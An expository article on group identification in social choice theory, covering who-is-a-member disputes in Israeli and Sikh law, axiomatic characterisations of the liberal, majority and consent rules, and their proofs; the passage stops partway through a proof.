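# Group identification: combining individual judgements about who belongs to a group

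## Who belongs to a group, posed as a problem of combining opinions

Group identification is the problem of settling who belongs to a group when people disagree, whether the group is a nation, a faith, a profession or a circle of neighbours. Economists and philosophers study it with social choice theory, which examines ways of combining many people's views into one collective result. They start with each person's opinion on whether everyone, including themselves, is a member, and ask which ways of turning these opinions into a single list of members are reasonable. The philosopher Asa Kasher raised the question informally around 1990. He and the economist Ariel Rubinstein then treated it mathematically in *On the Question "Who is a J?"* (1997), where "J" can stand for any collective.

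People can disagree for centuries about who is a true member of their nation or church, and Kasher and Rubinstein grant that a society ordinarily has nothing to decide. It has to decide when a right or a piece of property goes to members only, as in their examples of Jewish immigration to Israel and the guardianship of Sikh temples. *Procedural Group Identification* (Dimitrov, Sung and Xu, 2006) adds the case of a newly formed country that has to work out how far a nationality extends.

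### Two cases that force a decision

Israel's Law of Return of 1950 gives every Jew the right to immigrate, but the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Law of Return (1950)* notes that the original law did not define a Jew. Daniel Tauber, writing on a law blog, recounts that the Supreme Court at one point took a person's own statement of being Jewish as the test, and that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, reversed this in 1970. The resulting definition, in the consolidated text on Refworld, the UN refugee agency's document library, counts as a Jew anyone who has a Jewish mother or has converted to Judaism, and who does not belong to another religion. The right to immigrate also covers a Jew's spouse, children and grandchildren, and the children's and grandchildren's spouses, so a person can have it without being a Jew under the definition.

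Since then, much of the dispute has been about the word "converted". In 2021 nine High Court justices ruled that the state must recognise Reform and Conservative conversions performed in Israel within a recognised Jewish community. On 12 November 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered the state to recognise a private Orthodox conversion court too. The case began with a Filipino caretaker who had converted there in 2018 (Israel National News, *Supreme Court orders Israel to recognize private Orthodox conversions*, 2026). Politicians, meanwhile, have tried to restrict recognition. A bill by Simcha Rothman, a member of the last Knesset, would have recognised only conversions "according to *halacha*", Jewish religious law. The Jewish Agency, a semi-governmental body with a historic role in immigration, criticised the bill in a rare public rebuke (Gross, *Jewish Agency chides Israeli coalition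 for bills that 'undermine Jewish pluralism'*, 2026). In November 2026, two days after a new Knesset took office, Limor Son Har-Melech of the Otzma Yehudit party submitted a bill with the same wording. The 1970 definition was still in force then.

The new bill does not define "according to *halacha*". The Jerusalem Post's *Otzma Yehudit submits Law of Return change challenging Diaspora conversion* (2026) raises the question of who would decide, and recalls that in 2008 and 2009 the Supreme Rabbinical Court annulled conversions from the Rabbinate's own state system, until the High Court intervened. Defining membership by a criterion shifts the disagreement to whose interpretation of that criterion counts.

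By the 1920s Sikh reformers in Punjab were forcing out temple custodians whose theology and conduct they rejected, and control of the temples, or gurdwaras, depended partly on who counted as a Sikh. Under the Sikh Gurdwaras Act of 1925, if anyone questions whether a living person is a Sikh, the answer depends on whether that person makes a solemn declaration. Originally, the person had to declare that they were a Sikh and believed in the Guru Granth Sahib (the Sikh scripture) and the ten Gurus. The Institute of Sikh Studies' *Sikh Gurdwaras Amendment Act 1930 its genesis* describes how parties to the temple disputes soon tried to turn this definition to their own advantage. The clause that replaced it in 1930, which the legal database Indian Kanoon reproduces, also requires the person to declare that they have no other religion. A separate Delhi Act of 1971, on the government's India Code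 site, adds unshorn hair to the definition, but a declaration still settles any dispute.

Punjab's legislators relied on a person's own word, given in a prescribed formula, while Israel's replaced that test with one based on descent and conversion. Under both laws, other people's opinions of a living candidate do not count. But the Punjab Act also accepts a dead person as a Sikh if others knew them as one in life.

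### Kasher's proposal

Kasher suggested taking everybody's opinion into account. Each person in a society has a view about whether each person, themselves included, is a J, and the answer to "who is a J?" is a function of all these views. He wanted the function to be fair in a sense taken from John Rawls's theory of justice: no view starts with a privilege or a handicap. Dimitrov and colleagues report that the method was to be free of "some partisan view of the nature of the collective". This is attractive in the Israeli case, where rabbis of different denominations will not agree on a definition of conversion, and any definition a legislature picks will favor one side. Kasher's own method starts from the people whom everyone counts as members and lets them bring in others. His question was a more lasting contribution than this method, and it leaves room for many others.

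It also leaves open whether opinions about membership are evidence of a fact or help to make someone a member. They are evidence, and can be wrong, when the group consists of people who have a property whatever anyone thinks, such as a medical degree or a mother of a certain faith. Kasher and Rubinstein illustrate the difference with two dictionary senses of "family". Parents and their children are a family as a matter of fact. A family in the sense of people who descend, or claim to descend, from a common ancestor depends on what people believe about their descent.

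Whether opinions are evidence of membership or create it matters for the choice of method. Suppose they are evidence, and five people, including the candidate, judge independently, each with a 70% chance of being right. A majority of them is right 84% of the time. The candidate's word alone is right 70% of the time, and would beat the majority only if candidates were right at least about 89% of the time while the others stayed at 70%. If opinions create membership, there is no independent fact for the majority to get right, so the case for one method over another has to rest on fairness or on a person's claim to decide who they are. Kasher and Rubinstein think this claim has force for political collectives and much less for professional ones.

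The same formalism fits both readings. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, a review of a neighbouring field, List (2009) notes that this is true of judgements in general. Accepting a proposition may mean believing it true or wanting it to be true, and the mathematics is the same either way.

### The model

Let N = {1, …, n} be the set of people. Everyone is both a judge and a candidate, unlike in an ordinary election or a hiring committee. Write P(i, j) = 1 if person i counts person j as a member, and P(i, j) = 0 if not. There are no abstentions and no degrees of belonging. The n by n table P is called a *profile*. Row i shows whom i counts as members, column j shows everyone's opinions about j, and the diagonal shows people's opinions of themselves.

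A *membership rule*, which the papers call a collective identity function, is a function f that assigns a set of members f(P) ⊆ N to every possible profile P. With five people, a profile has 25 cells, so there are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible profiles. The rule must assign a set of members to each of them, including the one in which nobody names anybody.

Here is one with five people.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
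|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's opinion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's opinion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C's opinion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D's opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E's opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A is the easy case. C and E each have one vote, but B cast the vote for C, who denies being a member, whereas E voted for themselves.

Under the *liberal rule*, people are members exactly when they consider themselves members, so the diagonal of P gives f(P) = {A, B, D, E}. *Majority rule* admits anyone with more than n/2 votes, here at least three, and gives {A, B}. *Unanimity* admits only those with all n votes and gives {A}. Most people would consider each rule reasonable in some setting, but the three produce different groups from the same opinions.

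### The axioms

Kasher and Rubinstein choose among rules using the axiomatic method, which they borrow from economics. They state conditions, or axioms, that a good rule should meet and then determine which rules meet all of them. Anyone who dislikes the resulting rule can look for an axiom to reject.

Under *consensus*, a person is in the group if everyone counts them in, and out if everyone counts them out. In the example this decides only A's membership, since opinions on each of the others are divided.

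*Independence* means that a person's membership depends only on opinions about that person, which fill one column of the table. A rule that admits whoever has the most votes violates independence. In the example, that rule admits only A, who has five votes. If B and C remove A from their lists, A drops to three votes and ties with B, so the rule admits B too, even though nobody has changed their opinion of B. Kasher and Rubinstein also use a milder condition, weak independence, which lets a person's membership also depend on who else becomes a member.

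*Monotonicity* means that gaining votes never makes a person lose membership. Under majority rule, B is a member with three votes and remains one if D also votes for B. A rule that admits anyone with an odd number of votes would exclude B after that fourth vote.

The next two axioms both concern equal treatment and are easy to confuse. *Symmetry* means that renaming people, as judges and as candidates at once, only renames the result. A dictatorship of A, under which A's list is always the answer, breaks it. In the example, the dictatorship gives {A, B}. If the names A and B are swapped throughout the table, the person now called A has the longer list, so the result becomes {A, B, C}, although swapping the names in {A, B} leaves that set unchanged. (Kasher and Rubinstein need only a weaker version, in which two people whose positions in a profile mirror each other are both in or both out.)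 *Anonymity* means that the result does not depend on who holds which opinion, so shuffling the rows of the table does not change it. If C and E exchange lists in the example, every column total stays the same, and so does the majority result. But E no longer names E, so the liberal rule's result changes to {A, B, D}.

The liberal rule therefore treats everyone alike in the sense of symmetry, while giving each person a special say over their own membership. Anonymity rules out that special say, so it is the stricter axiom about judges. It does not imply symmetry, however, because a rule that always admits A and nobody else favours A even though its result does not depend on who holds which opinion.

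*Duality* means that the group comes out the same whether people are asked who is in or who is out. If every 1 in the table becomes a 0 and every 0 becomes a 1, people are naming the non-members. Majority rule then picks out C, D and E, the same people it left out before. Unanimity picks out nobody, since no one has five votes against them, so everybody belongs. Kasher and Rubinstein notice an imbalance of this kind in Kasher's own method, which treats being a J and being a non-J differently.

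In symbols, with π standing for any permutation of the people:

| Axiom | Condition on f | Liberal | Majority (n odd) | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | if P(i, j) = 1 for all i, then j ∈ f(P); if P(i, j) = 0 for all i, then j ∉ f(P) | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence | if P(i, j) = P′(i, j) for all i, then j ∈ f(P) exactly when j ∈ f(P′) | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | if j ∈ f(P), and P′ differs from P only by some 0s in column j becoming 1s, then j ∈ f(P′) | yes | yes | yes |
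| Symmetry | if P′(π(i), π(j)) = P(i, j) for all i and j, then f(P′) = π(f(P)) | yes | yes | yes |
| Anonymity | if P′(π(i), j) = P(i, j) for all i and j, then f(P′) = f(P) | no | yes | yes |
| Duality | f(1 − P) = N \ f(P) | yes | yes | no |

With an odd number of people, majority rule is the only rule that meets all the conditions. By independence, j's membership depends only on column j, and by anonymity it depends only on the number of 1s, or votes, in that column. By symmetry, the same numbers of votes suffice for every candidate, and by monotonicity these are all the numbers from some quota q upwards. By duality, a candidate with k votes must be in exactly when a candidate with n − k votes is out. So k ≥ q exactly when n − k < q, which gives q = (n + 1)/2. With an even number of people, no rule meets all the conditions, because a candidate with half the votes would have to be both in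 and out.

Any rule other than majority rule violates at least one of these axioms. Self-identification violates anonymity. To support it, Kasher and Rubinstein add an axiom called the liberal principle, which says that the group cannot be empty if somebody claims to belong, and cannot include everybody if somebody claims not to. Majority rule has a different problem, which is that it can give inconsistent answers about different people, or to different questions about one person.

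### Three judges

The standard illustration is a breach-of-contract case before three judges. List credits it to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who published it in 1986. Let p be the proposition that the contract obliged the defendant not to do a certain thing, and q the proposition that the defendant did it. By law the defendant is liable if and only if both are true, so a verdict of liable amounts to "p and q".

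| | Accepts p? | Accepts q? | Accepts "p and q"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Second judge | yes | no | no |
| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Court, by majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects "p and q". The defendant is therefore liable if the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not liable if it votes directly on the verdict. Majorities can endorse a contradictory set of propositions, a general problem that Philip Pettit and Christian List named the *discursive dilemma*.

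It became the starting point of judgement aggregation, the theory of how a group can form consistent judgements on connected propositions. The *agenda* is the set of propositions that everyone must judge, together with their negations. The court's agenda consists of p, q, "p and q", and their negations. A person's *judgement set* is the part of the agenda that the person accepts. It is complete if it contains one proposition from each pair, and consistent if everything in it can be true at once. The court's agenda allows eight complete judgement sets, of which four are consistent. Each of the three judges holds a different one of those four, but the majority's judgement set is one of the inconsistent ones.

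List also shows that majority voting can produce inconsistent judgements exactly when the agenda contains three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, but would be consistent if any one were removed. In the court example, these are p, q and "not (p and q)". A definition of membership with several requirements has the same form. Under the Delhi Act a Sikh must, among other things, follow the teachings of the Guru Granth Sahib and keep unshorn hair. On a panel of three, different majorities could find that a person meets each requirement and that the person is not a Sikh.

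The plain table of 0s and 1s contains no such connections. Its agenda consists of "A is a member", "B is a member" and so on, along with their negations. For five people, all 32 possible lists of members are consistent, so majority voting column by column cannot produce a contradiction. It can do so once a single outside requirement is added. Kasher and Rubinstein consider groups that everyone agrees are neither empty nor all-inclusive, which is the proper-subset condition. Suppose three people accept this condition, and person 1 names {1, 2}, person 2 names {1, 3} and person 3 names {2, 3}. Each candidate has two votes out of three, so majority rule admits all of them, which violates the condition that all three people accepted.

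## Self-identification and the axioms that single it out

Kasher and Rubinstein gave the first axiomatic characterisation of the liberal rule, a set of axioms that only this rule satisfies: consensus, monotonicity, weak independence, a pairwise form of symmetry and the liberal principle. Later authors shortened the list, corrected a mistake in the original paper and derived the same rule from axioms that do not mention people's opinions of themselves.

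### The theorem and its proof

Monotonicity here also means that a non-member cannot become a member by losing a vote. Pairwise symmetry, weak independence and the liberal principle need exact statements.

*Pairwise symmetry* requires the group to include both or neither of two people, j and k, whose positions in a profile are symmetric. This means that j and k hold the same opinions of everyone else, and each other person has the same opinion of j as of k. In addition, both or neither claim membership, and j's opinion of k matches k's opinion of j.

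*Weak independence* concerns two profiles, P and P′. Suppose that each person's opinion of person i is the same in both profiles, and that everyone other than i has the same status, in or out, under f(P) and f(P′). Then i must also have the same status under f(P) and f(P′).

The *liberal principle* requires that f(P) is not empty if P(i, i) = 1 for at least one person i, and that f(P) is not the whole of N if P(i, i) = 0 for at least one person i. The person who gets in need not be the one who claimed to belong. For example, with two or more people, a rule that always admits only person 1 satisfies the principle even though it ignores every opinion, because its result is never empty and never the whole of N.

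All five axioms treat being in and being out alike, so it is enough to prove that everyone who claims membership gets it. Exchanging "in" and "out" throughout the argument then proves that everyone who denies membership stays out. Suppose that a rule satisfies the axioms but leaves out person i, who claims to belong, in some profile P₁. Kasher and Rubinstein derive a contradiction from two further profiles.

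1. In P₂, everyone except i withdraws any vote for i, and all other opinions stay as they were. By monotonicity i is still out. Call the resulting group M.
2. In P₃, each person in M, and also i, names only themselves. Everyone else names nobody. By consensus, nobody outside M ∪ {i} is a member. Any two people in M ∪ {i} mirror each other, so they are all in or all out. Since i claims membership, the group cannot be empty, so it is M ∪ {i}.
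3. In both P₂ and P₃, only i names i. Everyone else also has the same status in both: the people in M are in and the others are out. By weak independence, i should have the same status too, but i is out in P₂ and in in P₃.

The five-person example from the first section shows where majority rule fails. Majority rule admitted A and B but left out E, who claims membership and has no other supporter. Here P₂ is the original profile and M is {A, B}. In P₃, A, B and E name only themselves, while C and D name nobody. Majority rule then admits nobody, because no one has more than one vote out of five. This violates the liberal principle, because the group is empty even though three people claim to belong.

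With full independence instead of weak independence, the proof is shorter and doesn't need symmetry. Suppose i names only themselves and everyone else names nobody. By consensus and the liberal principle, the group is {i}. By independence, i is in the group whenever i's only vote is their own, and by monotonicity extra votes for i cannot remove them. Kasher and Rubinstein need M, and symmetry to handle it, only because weak independence requires everyone else's status to be the same in the two profiles being compared.

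### Sung and Dimitrov's correction

Kasher and Rubinstein also tried to show that none of their axioms is superfluous. For each one they constructed a rule meant to violate it and satisfy the other four. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"*, found that two of these rules fail to do this and that no other rules could.

The rule meant to violate only consensus assumes an odd number of people. If an odd number of them claim membership, the claimants form the group, and if an even number do, everyone else forms it. Suppose three people all judge that only persons 1 and 2 belong. Persons 1 and 2 claim membership, so the group contains only person 3, whom nobody named, and the rule violates consensus as intended. But if nobody claims membership, the count is zero, which is even, so everybody becomes a member. This violates the liberal principle as well.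 Kasher and Rubinstein had argued that the group could include everybody only if everybody claimed to belong.

Their rule for monotonicity admits anyone whose list contains only themselves. If three people all hold the list {1, 2}, nobody gets in, so the rule violates both consensus and the liberal principle. Sung and Dimitrov show that it also violates weak independence. When the three lists are {1}, {2, 3} and {1}, the group is {1}. If person 2 drops person 3, the group becomes {1, 2}, although nobody's opinion about 2 has changed and neither has the status of 1 or 3. The rule does not even violate monotonicity, because membership depends only on a person's own list, and withdrawing their vote for themselves can only keep them out. Of the five axioms, it satisfies only monotonicity and pairwise symmetry.

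The other three rules work, but one needs a better illustration. To violate weak independence, Kasher and Rubinstein start with the people whom everyone names, then repeatedly add those who name themselves and whom all current members name. In their illustration, person 3 joins without naming themselves, which the rule does not allow. The example works if persons 1, 2 and 3 submit the lists {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, in which case the rule admits all three. If person 3 then adds person 2 to their list, everyone names 2, so the starting group becomes {1, 2}. Person 2 does not name 3, so 3 is now excluded, although nobody has changed their opinion of 3, and persons 1 and 2 are members in both cases.

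Consensus and monotonicity follow from the other axioms, so no example can show that either is independent of them. Sung and Dimitrov prove that the liberal rule is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, weak independence and the liberal principle.

They first show that if everyone holds the same list S, the group is S. By symmetry, everyone on the list has the same status, and so does everyone off it, so the only possible results are ∅, S, N \ S and N. If S is empty, everybody denies membership, so the liberal principle excludes N and the group is empty. If S is N, everybody claims membership, so the principle excludes ∅ and the group is N. For any other list, somebody claims membership and somebody denies it, so the principle excludes both ∅ and N, which leaves S and N \ S.

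Induction on the size of S rules out N \ S. Let i be a person on the list S, and let T be the list containing i and everyone not on S. The complement of T is S without i, which has one person fewer than S, so by the induction hypothesis the common list T produces the group T. Suppose the common list S produced N \ S. Everyone names i under both lists, and every other person would have the same status under both, but i would be in the group under T and out of it under S. This contradicts weak independence. The same argument with "in" and "out" exchanged covers the complement of S.

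Consensus now follows. Suppose everyone names i, but the rule produces a group M without i. If everyone instead named exactly the members of M ∪ {i}, the group would be M ∪ {i}. The two profiles would have the same opinions about i and the same status for everyone else, but i's status would differ, so weak independence would fail again. A similar argument covers a person whom nobody names.

Doing without monotonicity takes more work, because Kasher and Rubinstein used it to remove other people's votes for i, and the shorter set of axioms does not allow that. Sung and Dimitrov instead build profiles that keep every opinion about i. Suppose again that i claims membership but is not in the group. Let M₁ be the members who consider i a member and M₀ the members who do not, and divide the other non-members into N₁ and N₀ in the same way.

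- Let everyone who names i, including i, hold the list M₀ ∪ M₁ ∪ {i}, and let everyone else hold the list M₀. By consensus, the people in M₀ are in and those in N₀ and N₁ are out. The people in M₁ ∪ {i} mirror each other, so they are all in or all out. If they are in, everyone except i has the same status as in the original profile, and i does not, which contradicts weak independence.
- If they are out, the group is M₀. Now let i and each person in M₀ name only themselves, let everyone in M₁ and N₁ hold the list M₀ ∪ {i}, and let everyone in N₀ name nobody. By consensus, symmetry and the liberal principle, the group is M₀ ∪ {i}. Opinions about i and everyone else's status are the same as in the previous profile, but i is now in, which is again a contradiction.

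When there are at least two people, none of these three axioms can be dropped. The rule that always admits person 1 alone violates only symmetry, and the rule that never admits anyone violates only the liberal principle. Sung and Dimitrov give a rule that violates only weak independence. It admits exactly the people who deny their own membership, unless everybody claims to be a member or nobody does, in which case it follows the liberal rule. Sung and Dimitrov take the redundancy of two other natural axioms as a sign of how strong these three are, especially the liberal principle.

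### Does the liberal principle assume the answer?

Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, point out that Kasher and Rubinstein's liberal axiom explicitly gives people's opinions of themselves a special status. One could object that the theorem's conclusion is then already contained in its assumptions.

The theorem is not strictly circular, since a rule can satisfy the liberal principle while ignoring all opinions. But the principle does decide the choice between self-identification and majority rule, because majority rule satisfies consensus, monotonicity, symmetry and even full independence, and violates only the liberal principle.

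Much depends on the word "claims", which refers to people's judgements about themselves. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems*, drop this reference to oneself in their axiom of *extreme liberalism*. The axiom requires that the group is not empty if anybody names anybody, and that it does not include everyone if anybody leaves anybody off their list. Together with consensus, monotonicity and independence, the first half of the axiom singles out the *inclusive rule*, which admits everyone who has at least one vote. The proof is the short one given above, except that the single vote for i can come from any person k. With the same three axioms, the second half singles out unanimity.

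The inclusive rule and unanimity disagree whenever opinions about a person are divided, so no rule satisfies both halves of extreme liberalism and the other three axioms. Fioravanti and Tohmé describe this as an impossibility for extreme liberalism, but it also depends on the other axioms, because the rule that always admits only person 1 satisfies both halves.

In all these results, the other axioms turn a condition on extreme cases into a rule for every case, and the condition determines whose single vote counts. Kasher and Rubinstein's version of the condition mentions only people's opinions of themselves, and the liberal rule counts only those opinions. Samet and Schmeidler are therefore right that the special status of these opinions comes from the condition. A better argument for self-identification would have to derive that status from something else.

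### Letting Hobbits decide who Hobbits are

Samet and Schmeidler offer such an argument, based on the political principle of self-determination. This principle gives a nation the right to form its own state and choose its government, which presupposes that it is clear who belongs to the nation. When membership is disputed, it seems natural to let the members settle it. In their example, Hobbits should decide who Hobbits are. This looks circular, because one must know who the Hobbits are to know whose opinions count. Samet and Schmeidler avoid the circle in two ways.

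*Exclusive self-determination* requires that if a rule selects a group H from everyone's opinions, it still selects H after people outside H change their opinions about people in H in any way. Majority rule fails this requirement in the five-person example, where it selects {A, B}. B has three votes, one of them from C, who is not a member. If C withdraws that vote, B is no longer in the group.

*Affirmative self-determination* requires the Hobbits to be the same people as the definers of Hobbits. A profile P records who names whom as a Hobbit. Swapping its rows and columns gives a table, Pᵗ, in which each column contains the opinions a person holds instead of the opinions held about them. The rule f picks out the Hobbits when applied to P and the definers when applied to Pᵗ, so the axiom is f(P) = f(Pᵗ). In the example, majority rule gives {A, B} as the Hobbits but {B, C} as the definers,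 because B and C are the people who name at least three people. The liberal rule gives {A, B, D, E} for both tables because it uses only the diagonal, which the swap leaves unchanged.

Samet and Schmeidler prove that the liberal rule is the only rule that satisfies either axiom together with monotonicity, duality and full independence. Both proofs use the fact that a person whom everyone names must be in the group. Suppose such a person k were out. By duality, k would be in when nobody names k, so k would lose membership by gaining everyone's vote, which violates monotonicity. Duality also makes it enough to consider people who claim membership.

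The proof for affirmative self-determination is short. If k claims to belong in profile P, we can change k's list so that k names everybody without changing any opinion about k. By independence, k's status does not change. By affirmative self-determination, swapping the rows and columns does not change k's status either. After the swap, k's column consists entirely of 1s, so k is in.

For exclusive self-determination, suppose k claims to belong but is out. Add votes for k one at a time until everyone names k and k is in. At some point one person m's vote moves k from out to in. This person is not k, because k had already voted for themselves. Only opinions about k have changed, so by independence m's status is the same before and after.

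If m is not a Hobbit, then once k is in, m can expel k by changing one opinion. The axiom forbids a non-Hobbit from expelling a Hobbit this way. If m is a Hobbit, suppose we ask everyone before the vote, when k is out, who the non-Hobbits are. By duality, the resulting group includes k but not m, and m can again remove k by changing one opinion. Both cases contradict the axiom, so k was in from the start.

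Neither axiom refers to anyone's opinion of themselves, so the objection to the liberal principle does not apply. Samet and Schmeidler conclude that a collective's right to define itself reduces to each individual's right to define themselves as part of it. This reduction comes largely from independence, which requires the rule to settle k's membership from opinions about k alone, without checking which judges are Hobbits. The only judge whose membership status is certain to match k's is k. Someone who thinks that Hobbits should decide jointly, by admitting newcomers whom existing Hobbits accept, has no reason to agree to independence. Samet and Schmeidler acknowledge that independence is incompatible with rules that let only some people decide, such as those whom everyone already accepts.

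The self-determination axioms establish whose opinion counts. Monotonicity has a smaller role, and is needed so that saying yes gets a person in. In *On the characterization of liberalism by Samet and Schmeidler*, Ju (2013) reports that the published version of the theorems, from 2003, replaces the working paper's duality axiom with non-degeneracy, which requires that each person be in under some profile and out under another. Ju reaches the results with weaker axioms and then drops monotonicity. This leaves a larger family of "self-dependent" rules, under which a person's status depends only on their own opinion of themselves, including a rule that admits exactly the people who deny belonging.

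### Giving everyone a decision

Fioravanti and Tohmé also derive the liberal rule without assuming the liberal principle. Person i is decisive over person j if j is a member exactly when i names j, whatever anyone else thinks. Their axiom of *decisiveness* requires each person to be decisive over somebody, possibly themselves. Their examples are parents choosing a religion for their children or deciding whether a baby goes on a rollercoaster. They present the axiom as a contrast to liberalism, but with more than two people, the liberal rule is the only one that satisfies both decisiveness and pairwise symmetry.

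Two people cannot both be decisive over the same candidate, because they might disagree. So if each of n people is decisive over at least one of n candidates, each person is decisive over exactly one candidate, and each candidate has exactly one decisive person. Fioravanti and Tohmé give a three-person example in which this conflicts with symmetry, and a similarly short argument covers any larger group. Suppose i is decisive over someone else, j, and i names j and a third person, k, while nobody else names anybody. Then j and k mirror each other, so symmetry requires both to be in or both to be out. But j is in because i names j, and k is out because the person decisive over k is not i and so names nobody. Each person must therefore be decisive over themselves. With only two people, a rule under which each decides about the other satisfies both axioms.

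This derivation gives no special weight to self-opinions at the start, but it assumes that one person's opinion settles each case. Fioravanti and Tohmé note that this decisiveness implies consensus, monotonicity and independence. Decisiveness also excludes majority rule before symmetry is assumed, so the derivation will not persuade anyone who thinks that membership should be a shared decision. They also consider *semidecisive* people, whose power works in one direction only. Either their yes is enough to admit a candidate or their no is enough to exclude one. If at least two people have such power over two different candidates, the liberal rule is no longer the only one possible. Unanimity also qualifies because anyone's no keeps a candidate out, and the inclusive rule qualifies because anyone's yes lets a candidate in.

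In other characterisations too, different axioms play different roles. *Group Identification* (Miller, 2007) requires that society reach the same result whether it asks about a group directly or through two other groups that define it. This leads to the one-vote rules, under which a single opinion settles each person's membership. Self-identification is the only one of these that treats everyone alike. *Multinary group identification* (Cho and Ju, 2017) proves that when society sorts people into several groups at once, independence, symmetry and non-degeneracy together imply the liberal rule. *Fairness in group identification* (Cho, 2018) replaces symmetry with the much weaker requirement of equal treatment of equals, but then needs some simple extra properties to exclude three other families of rules.

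### Where self-identification is appropriate

Kasher and Rubinstein do not offer their theorem as a case for self-identification. They compare it with Kenneth Arrow's theorem that only a dictatorship satisfies certain conditions on combining preferences, which nobody reads as support for dictatorship. Kasher did not adopt the liberal principle, because he wanted to derive a method from fairness alone and did not think the principle followed from fairness. His method satisfies the other four axioms.

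The liberal principle's exact wording supports Kasher and Rubinstein's view that people have a stronger claim to decide who they are in political groups than in professional ones. Suppose a village has no doctor and an untrained villager claims to be one. The liberal principle then implies that the village has at least one doctor, which is absurd. If the villager instead claims to belong to a national minority that nobody else there recognises, it is much less strange to conclude that the village has at least one member of that minority.

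More recent work has mostly studied rules that give self-opinion less than complete control. *On reaching social consent* (Cho and Moreno-Ternero, 2024) characterises consent rules, under which people's views of themselves stand only if enough others share them. Seongkyu Park's *Weakened Liberal Rule Respecting Others' Consensus*, a 2008 conference paper published in a journal in 2025, characterises a rule that differs from self-identification only in requiring at least one other person to agree. Park proves that in a specific setting its results converge in probability to those of the liberal rule. The extra requirement is easy to meet in a large society. If each of 100 other people independently has a 5% chance of agreeing with a claimant, at least one of them agrees 99.4% of the time.

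A claimant whom nobody else accepts is rare under such assumptions, but most actual disputes over self-identification are about claims that some people accept and others reject. Craven (2023) discusses access to gender-specific changing rooms and participation in sports, where many people hold that individuals have the right to decide their own category and others hold that some self-designations should be open to challenge. National censuses and large surveys may collect only self-designations, and Craven notes that critics then reject the conclusions others draw from the data.

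## Consent rules, which weigh a person's own view against the views of others

A society may want to give people's opinions of themselves extra weight without letting those opinions settle every case. For example, Samet and Schmeidler observe that in most liberal democracies, people need supporters to get on the ballot for public office, but only a relatively small group rather than a majority. They studied such rules in a 1998 working paper and named them *consent rules* in the published article of 2003.

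A consent rule sets one quota, s, for people who say they belong and another, t, for people who say they do not. The person's own opinion counts towards the quota.

- If P(j, j) = 1, then j is a member exactly when at least s people, including j, count j in.
- If P(j, j) = 0, then j is a non-member exactly when at least t people, including j, count j out.

When a person's view of their own membership falls short of its quota, the rule gives the opposite result. With a high t, others can therefore make someone a member against their will.

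In the five-person example, A, B, D and E claim to belong. If s = t = 2, A, B and D get in with five, three and two votes, but E has only their own vote and stays out. C denies belonging, and A, D and E agree, so C stays out too. The group is {A, B, D}. D's second vote comes from C, who is not a member. C could therefore remove D from the group by withdrawing that vote, so this rule violates exclusive self-determination.

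### What a person's own vote weighs

The two quotas are easier to compare if we count only other people's votes. A person who claims to belong needs s − 1 of them. A person who denies belonging still becomes a member if fewer than t people, including themselves, count them out, which happens when at least n − t + 1 others count them in. Saying yes instead of no therefore reduces the number of votes needed from others by (n − t + 1) − (s − 1) = n + 2 − s − t.

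Every consent rule can be written as a weighted vote. Person j's own vote has weight n + 2 − s − t, everyone else's vote has weight 1, and j is in the group if the votes for j add up to at least n − t + 1. With five people and s = t = 2, a person's own vote has weight 3, and a candidate needs 4 points out of 7. D gets 3 + 1 = 4 and is in, while E gets 3 and is out. C gets only B's vote, for 1 point, and is also out.

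Samet and Schmeidler require s + t to be at most n + 2 because a larger sum would give people's own votes a negative weight. Suppose five people use s = t = 4, and two others name j. If j denies belonging, only three people count j out, one short of the quota, so j is in. If j claims to belong, j has three votes, also one short of the quota, so j is out. Gaining a vote makes j lose membership, which violates monotonicity. Çengelci (2006), in *Collective Identity Determination as an Aggregation*, calls a rule "non-spiteful" if it never contradicts both of a person's possible votes in this way, and shows that for rules with two quotas this property, monotonicity and the limit on s + t are equivalent. Yang and Dimitrov (2018), in *How hard is it to control a group?*, drop the limit because they study how hard it is to manipulate a result, and their analysis does not depend on monotonicity.

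Several rules from the earlier sections belong to this family. The last column of the table gives their results for the five-person example.

| Quotas (n = 5) | Others' votes a claimant needs | Others' votes that admit a denier | Weight of own vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, t = 1 (liberal) | 0 | impossible | 5 | {A, B, D, E} |
| s = 2, t = 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | {A, B, D} |
| s = 3, t = 3 (majority) | 2 | 3 | 1 | {A, B} |
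| s = 5, t = 1 (unanimity) | 4 | impossible | 1 | {A} |
| s = 1, t = 5 (inclusive) | 0 | 1 | 1 | {A, B, C, D, E} |
| s = 4, t = 3 (others only) | 3 | 3 | 0 | {A} |

When both quotas equal s, a person's vote on their own membership has weight n − 2s + 2, and the side with more than half of the total weight wins. Samet and Schmeidler present the weighted vote in this form. With s = 1, a person's own vote has weight n and outweighs the n − 1 others combined, which gives the liberal rule. Raising s by one lowers that weight by two.

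The largest equal quota depends on whether n is odd or even. If n is odd, it is (n + 1)/2, and the candidate's own vote weighs 1, like any other, which gives majority rule. If n is even, it is n/2 + 1, and the candidate's own vote weighs nothing, so a majority of the n − 1 other people decides. With the next lower quota, n/2, the candidate's own vote weighs 2, which amounts to majority rule among all n people with the candidate's opinion breaking ties.

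### The characterisation

Samet and Schmeidler's working paper shows that, when anonymity is dropped from the characterisation of majority rule, the rules that satisfy independence, monotonicity, symmetry and duality are exactly the consent rules with equal quotas. The 2003 article, whose theorems Çengelci's thesis sets out, also drops duality. Monotonicity, independence and symmetry characterise the whole family of consent rules with two quotas, s and t, and adding duality forces s = t.

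The proof narrows down, axiom by axiom, what a rule can take into account.

1. By independence, j's status depends only on column j, which contains everyone's opinion of j.
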